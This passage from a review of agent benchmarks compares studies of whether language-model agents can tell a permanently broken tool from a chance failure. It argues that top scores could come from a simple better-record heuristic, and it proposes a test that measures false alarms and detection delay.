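| Calendar tools | Up to three | No | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
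| AdaExploreBench | One | No | GPT-6 Sol, Gemini-3.8-Flash |
| *Lessons from Luck* | None | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Altered terminal tasks | Before the run | Not by design | GPT-5.5 |
| STT-Arena | During the task | Not by design | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
| EvoBelief's keys | One | No | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Only the planet game and part of AutumnBench mix lasting changes with random outcomes. In both, the instructions told the models to expect a change. The models tested in these two are well behind the best of December 2026, and the other studies did not include the strongest models either.

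Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol come closest to telling a changed environment from a chance failure, since chance failures did not mislead them. But an agent could get the same perfect result by always choosing the tool with the better record. If the better tool in the sample task broke permanently, such an agent would keep choosing it through 95 failures in a row before that tool's overall success rate fell below the other's.

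A fairer test would start every task with the same failure and let the agent continue for many runs. The tool would recover in half of the tasks and stay broken in the other half. Researchers could then report the two measures required of any other detector: the false-alarm rate (how often an agent abandons a working tool) and the detection delay (how many runs it wastes on a broken one).
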